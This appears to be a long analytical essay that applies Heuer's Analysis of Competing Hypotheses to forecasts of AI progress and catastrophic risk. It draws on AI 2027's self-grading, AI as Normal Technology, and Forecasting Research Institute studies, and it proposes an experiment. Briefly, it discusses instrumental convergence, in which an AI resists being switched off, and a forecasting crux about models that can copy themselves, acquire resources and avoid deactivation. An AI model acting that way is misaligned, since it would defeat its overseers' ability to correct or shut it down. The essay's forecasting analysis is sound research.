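Gradual progress gets the fewest minuses because it is so broad. It covers everything from slightly better than 2026 to just short of 900 projects, so hardly any finding would be surprising enough to count as a minus. Counting minuses therefore favors hypotheses that make few definite predictions. Under Bayes' rule, breadth is a disadvantage because each finding has only a middling likelihood under a broad hypothesis, such as 60% where it would have 90% under a more specific one.

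A broad hypothesis also covers more possible futures, which is usually a reason to give it a higher base rate, but the count leaves base rates out. If the analyst thought before she looked at the findings that gradual progress was more than about 1.9 times as probable as transformation, Bayes' rule ranks gradual progress first, as the count does, but it does so because of a base rate that the matrix doesn't include.

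Gradual progress's lead in the count is also fragile. If she lowered the likelihood of Anthropic's figure under gradual progress from 50% to 45%, that cell would become a minus and gradual progress would tie with transformation. The same change would reduce the product only from 0.065 to 0.058.

### Findings that repeat one another

The revenue figure is equally likely under every hypothesis, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. Fast-growing sales are as consistent with a plateau as with a transformation, because customers can find new uses for a product that has stopped improving.

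The mathematics result may be less useful than the matrix suggests. Both sides of the debate expected AI to reach top scores on existing benchmarks by 2028. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people who expect powerful AI to arrive late need not expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, because they may doubt that the scores mean much. If the FrontierMath result were as probable under gradual progress as under transformation, the evidence would favour transformation by only 1.4 to 1.

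The findings about task length, mathematics and Anthropic's research are also closely connected. A model that can reason reliably for longer will probably complete longer software tasks, solve harder mathematical problems and do more of its developer's research. Multiplying all three likelihoods therefore counts some of the same evidence more than once.

In the extreme case, the mathematics and the research add no information once the analyst knows about task length. She then deletes both rows, which makes the products for transformation and gradual progress equal, at 0.216 each. The table shows how this affects two readers who accept every likelihood in the matrix but start from different base rates, which are also invented.

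| | Transformation | Gradual progress | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical reader's base rates | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| After all five findings | 20% | 74% | 6% |
| After deleting the two repeats | 11% | 75% | 14% |
| Convinced reader's base rates | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After all five findings | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| After deleting the two repeats | 52% | 41% | 7% |

The findings only partly duplicate one another, so the right answers probably lie between the two versions. In both versions, the readers disagree about which outcome is most likely because their base rates differ. Arguing about benchmarks might not bring them any closer. They would do better to discuss why, before seeing any of these results, one of them thought transformation was five times as probable as the other did.

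### How *AI 2027* did in its first year

A detailed scenario has the advantage that its authors can check it early. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. It calculated a pace for each measurable prediction, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. The table gives some of the results.

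| | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 (starting from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

In *AI 2027*, a year of explosive progress begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, those 21 months become 32, so the explosive period would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

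Even the later range ends before the matrix's deadline of December 2030. The grading is therefore good evidence against the scenario's original dates but hardly any against transformation. An analyst who had used *AI 2027* itself as a column would have had to mark the slower pace as inconsistent with it, and might have concluded that the danger had passed.

The figure of 0.65 depends on the averaging method. The mean over the individual predictions was 0.75 and the median was 0.84, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The project averaged by category so that one subject would not dominate. This is sensible, and it gave a lower score than the mean or median of individual predictions, so the team can't have chosen it to make its results look better.

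Some of the other marks are less informative. The project found that most of its descriptive predictions were on track, but it admits that one long passage, on how companies train their models, was already true when the scenario came out. One of the worst marks was for how much AI speeds up research, largely because of the team's starting estimate. When the team wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. A team member later explained in a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog that their figure for early 2025 had been too high, and that their estimate for late 2025 was about what they had originally given for the start of the year.

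The grading can't show whether *AI 2027* is doing better than its rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor published no numbers for revenue or test scores, so nobody can calculate how probable the results were on their view. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, covering the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor found its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but its predictions about the effects on society mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. If that pattern holds, *AI 2027* will be more reliable about what AI can do than about how governments and the public will respond.

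### What could separate the accounts

*AI 2027* differs most from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* over where progress comes from. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, a company in *AI 2027* develops superintelligence more or less in isolation, whereas *AI as Normal Technology* argues that each advance depends on people using the last one in the real world. The AI Futures Project rejects this argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and disputes the "speed limits" on progress and the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly.

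The speed of research inside AI companies is therefore better evidence than another benchmark. In *AI 2027*, AI nearly doubles the pace of research on algorithms by the end of 2026 and multiplies it by ten in June 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, but they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if someone builds such an AI. Both sides would have to take a confirmed tenfold increase seriously.

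This is hard to confirm. The best study of programmers found that AI slowed them down in early 2025, and the later figures come mostly from companies' own staff and models. The AI Futures Project doubts that anyone will know with much confidence, even at the end of 2026, whether the explosive phase will begin in 2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made two predictions that someone could test sooner. They think AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

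This seems to contradict the prediction about persuasion, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an older experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. The objection is fair, though it makes the prediction hard to test, because few experimenters could ethically persuade people to seriously harm themselves. Under Heuer's eighth step, the two sides would agree in advance on a sacrifice large enough to count but small enough to test ethically.

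## What the experiments predict for comparing AI risk scenarios

People who argue about AI could agree on tests in advance without using the rest of ACH. Some may want to use the whole method and build a matrix that compares transformation, gradual progress and a plateau. Nobody appears to have tested ACH on a question like this, but the experiments with prisoners, graffiti and elections suggest what would happen if they did.

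### Six predictions

Suppose one group of people who follow AI closely uses ACH to compare the three outcomes, while a similar group reads the same findings and uses any method it likes. The confidence figures in the table are rough judgements. They would be higher if the test instead used another class of trainee analysts and another invented prisoner.

| Prediction about the ACH users | Main evidence | Confidence |
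|---|---|---|
| They will judge better which findings separate the outcomes | British trial: ratings of usefulness followed probability gain much more closely with ACH | 75% |
| Their probabilities will not be noticeably more accurate | No gain in the British trial or the experiment with duplicated cues | 85% |
| Their probabilities will be less coherent | Duplicated cues: totals were further from 100% after ACH | 60% |
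| They will use base rates less | British trial: 3 of 25 used them with ACH, 13 of 25 without | 70% |
| They will count related benchmarks as separate evidence | Duplicated cues: ACH users rated them as if independent | 80% |
| Many will depart from the steps | British trial: 19 of 25 counted evidence on both sides | 90% |

Comparing each finding with all three outcomes should stop an analyst from treating an AI company's rising revenue as evidence for a transformation. But the benefit will probably be smaller than it was for the British analysts, who had exact percentages to compare, because nobody knows how often a plateau follows a year of rapid progress in mathematics.

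The prediction about coherence is only slightly more likely than not to be right, because just one experiment found a clear effect. The prediction about base rates is stronger, but people who argue about AI risk often ask each other for their starting probabilities, and some will also consider them when they use the matrix.

The 80% for related benchmarks is the chance that ACH users will make the mistake at all. People who used a Bayesian procedure made it too, so the chance that ACH users will make it more often than the other group is closer to 55%.

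Users who ignore the counting rule will also avoid some of its faults, such as favouring gradual progress merely for being broad.

### How far the predictions transfer

Most participants in the experiments were novices who worked alone for about an hour. They usually had to work out something that was already true, and the researchers often knew the answer. Many people who compare AI scenarios are specialists who have defended a view in public. They have months to work, but they may wait decades to find out who was right.

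The extra time favours ACH because specialists could agree on what "consistent" means, check that their probabilities add up to 100% and merge the rows for benchmarks that measure much the same ability. A careful team therefore has the best chance of disproving the predictions about coherence and related benchmarks.

Specialists' commitment to their views could make ACH more useful or less. The British analysts showed little confirmation bias, so ACH had little to correct, whereas a specialist with a reputation at stake may have a lot. This is the best reason to think that ACH might improve accuracy here when it didn't in the trial. But a committed specialist also supplies her own ratings, which may reflect the same bias. People with strong views can also keep them after taking part in a careful joint study. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who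 had worked with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

ACH is harder to apply to AI risk scenarios because they are forecasts. The prisoner from Zuma already belonged to a tribe, and his language and clothes were signs of it. But a transformation in 2030 can't cause anything in 2026, so to estimate the likelihood of this year's findings, the analyst has to imagine all the ways of reaching a transformation and ask how many of them would have produced those findings.

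Much of the case for AI risk also consists of arguments, which fit badly into a matrix. One of them, instrumental convergence, is that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources and resist being switched off. People could have thought of this argument whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous, so its existence favours neither hypothesis. If it is sound, it belongs in the base rate. An ACH user who marks it and four similar arguments as inconsistent with safe AI will have five minuses before considering any observations.

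The base rates are in dispute. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons for extinction by AI. A defender of ACH could say that its lack of base rates is then an advantage, because analysts don't have to invent one.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives some support to this reply. It describes a die that you know has a star on at least one side and at most four. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a single probability would hide how little you know, but so would an ACH score. Leaving out base rates also has the same effect as assuming they are equal, which is a strong assumption when one hypothesis is human extinction. The prediction about base rates therefore applies well to AI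 risk, and neglecting them may do more harm here than in the trial.

Heuer expected users to improve with practice, but the long wait for an answer makes that harder. An analyst may fill in dozens of matrices about 2030 before she learns whether the first one misled her. Every method has this problem, not just ACH.

### Forecasters who looked for shared evidence

The most direct evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. Its participants didn't use ACH, but they followed several of Heuer's recommendations. They considered opposing views, looked for evidence that would distinguish between them, and said in advance how that evidence would change their minds.

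In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts). Over four months they made forecasts and tried to persuade each other, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that helped others. Neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

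Some readers thought that the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller study designed partly to test this. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

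The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The discussions may have contributed little even to this small movement. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

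Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. The strongest of about 250 ideas for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The table shows how this question would affect the estimates of one sceptic and one concerned participant, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael. Their result was the median of all 121 possible pairs.

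| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR will find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If METR finds the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of that finding and expect the gap to shrink by about 5%, or 1.2 points. (The 5% comes from a logarithmic measure, and a plain weighted average of the gaps in the table gives about 1.0 point.)

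Whether the gap should shrink at all depends on whose probability for the METR finding is right. If the chance is 31.5%, as Yael thinks, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. If it is 15%, as Blake thinks, the gap should shrink to 20.9. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, because if she did, she should already be less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* similarly argues that if one question were likely to settle a large disagreement, the people involved would already disagree less.

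Progress on familiar benchmarks would probably change estimates of catastrophic risk even less. The participants considered whether AI would solve one of several famous unsolved problems in mathematics by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk would be 20% if it did and 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' would be 0.12% and 0.10%. A row for such a result in an ACH matrix might help distinguish fast progress from slow progress, but these people would learn hardly anything from it about catastrophe.

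For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' would not change. The two groups could therefore enter very different likelihoods in the same row of the matrix, and both could be reasoning consistently from their beliefs about those researchers.

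The groups also started from different base rates. Sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while concerned participants started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, after humans arrived. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. They could have agreed on the most likely hypothesis in a matrix about AI's abilities even though their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150.

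These results support the predictions about base rates and accuracy only indirectly, since nobody used a matrix. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose people who disagreed strongly, and someone who starts at 0.1% would contradict her own estimate if she expected more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. The researchers also didn't ask how people would respond to several surprising answers at once. Resolving three cruxes might narrow the gap much more than resolving one, but it might add little if all three depend on the same advance in AI.

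### What the institute has found since

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores AI later achieved on three tests.

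| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The same improvements in language models raised all three scores, so multiplying the three likelihood ratios counts some of the same evidence more than once. ACH users will probably make this mistake with benchmarks. Multiplying gives a ratio of about 17 to 1 in favour of the experts, but the ratio is only 2.3 to 1 if the other two tests add nothing to the result on MATH. Even a ratio of 17 to 1 would only be evidence about who was better at predicting test scores, which may not carry over to predicting extinction.

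In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid by 2030. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. A reader who accepts these figures and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and slow progress 80% likely would put the chance of a catastrophe at 3.6%. If new evidence raised her probability of rapid progress to 60%, her estimate would rise only to 6.8%. Even a carefully completed matrix comparing speeds of progress therefore leaves most of the question about catastrophe unanswered.

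Better questions might help more than better scoring. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a procedure in which experts build simplified Bayesian networks of forecasting questions about AI risk. Unlike ACH, the procedure makes people consider how the answers to different questions are connected.

### An experiment that could prove the predictions wrong

Researchers could test ACH on AI questions with 200 people, not many more than the tournament had. Half would be AI specialists who had taken a public position on the risk, and half would be generalists with a good forecasting record. The researchers would randomly assign half of each group to a day's training in ACH. The others would spend the day learning about AI benchmarks and how businesses use AI, and could then choose their own methods. Everyone would work from the same documents over the same two weeks.

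Everyone would begin with an invented case about why a company's new AI model has suddenly improved. The researchers would supply four mutually exclusive and exhaustive explanations, with base rates and likelihoods, so that the case had a right answer. They would randomly assign some people different base rates and some an extra benchmark result that repeated one already in the file. They could then compare answers across versions to see how much people responded to each change, without relying on what people said about their reasoning.

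Each person would then forecast ten real events, drawn from a pool of 40, with outcomes due within a year. The pool would cover test scores, company revenue, business use and new laws, and each question would have three possible answers. The researchers would scale each person's probabilities to add up to 100% and calculate a Brier score, which is the sum of the squared errors, so lower is better. If someone gave the answers 60%, 30% and 10%, and the first came true, they would score 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26. Giving each answer a probability of one third would score 0.67.

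| Measure | Result that would count against the prediction |
|---|---|
| Match between ratings of usefulness and probability gain in the invented case | No closer with ACH |
| Brier score on the real questions | Significantly better with ACH |
| Distance of the original probabilities from a total of 100% | No greater with ACH |
| Change in the answers when the base rates change | At least as large with ACH |
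| Change in the answers when a benchmark result appears twice | Close to zero with ACH |
| Share of ACH users who count supporting evidence or overrule their matrix | Less than a quarter |

With 100 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of 0.4 standard deviations. It could miss a smaller benefit, but a benefit that small might not justify two weeks of a specialist's time.

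The main risk is that the real questions might all turn out the same way. If AI improved faster than most people expected, any method that happened to make its users bolder would look accurate, as the experts did on the three tests. The researchers should therefore include questions whose answers depend little on fast laboratory progress, and repeat the forecasts with new questions the following year.

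If the specialists who used ACH had significantly better Brier scores in both years, the prediction about accuracy would be wrong for people with firm views and enough time to question them, whom Heuer most wanted to help. The next experiment would then need a group that listed the hypotheses and the evidence but left out the ratings, to test whether the matrix caused the better scores.
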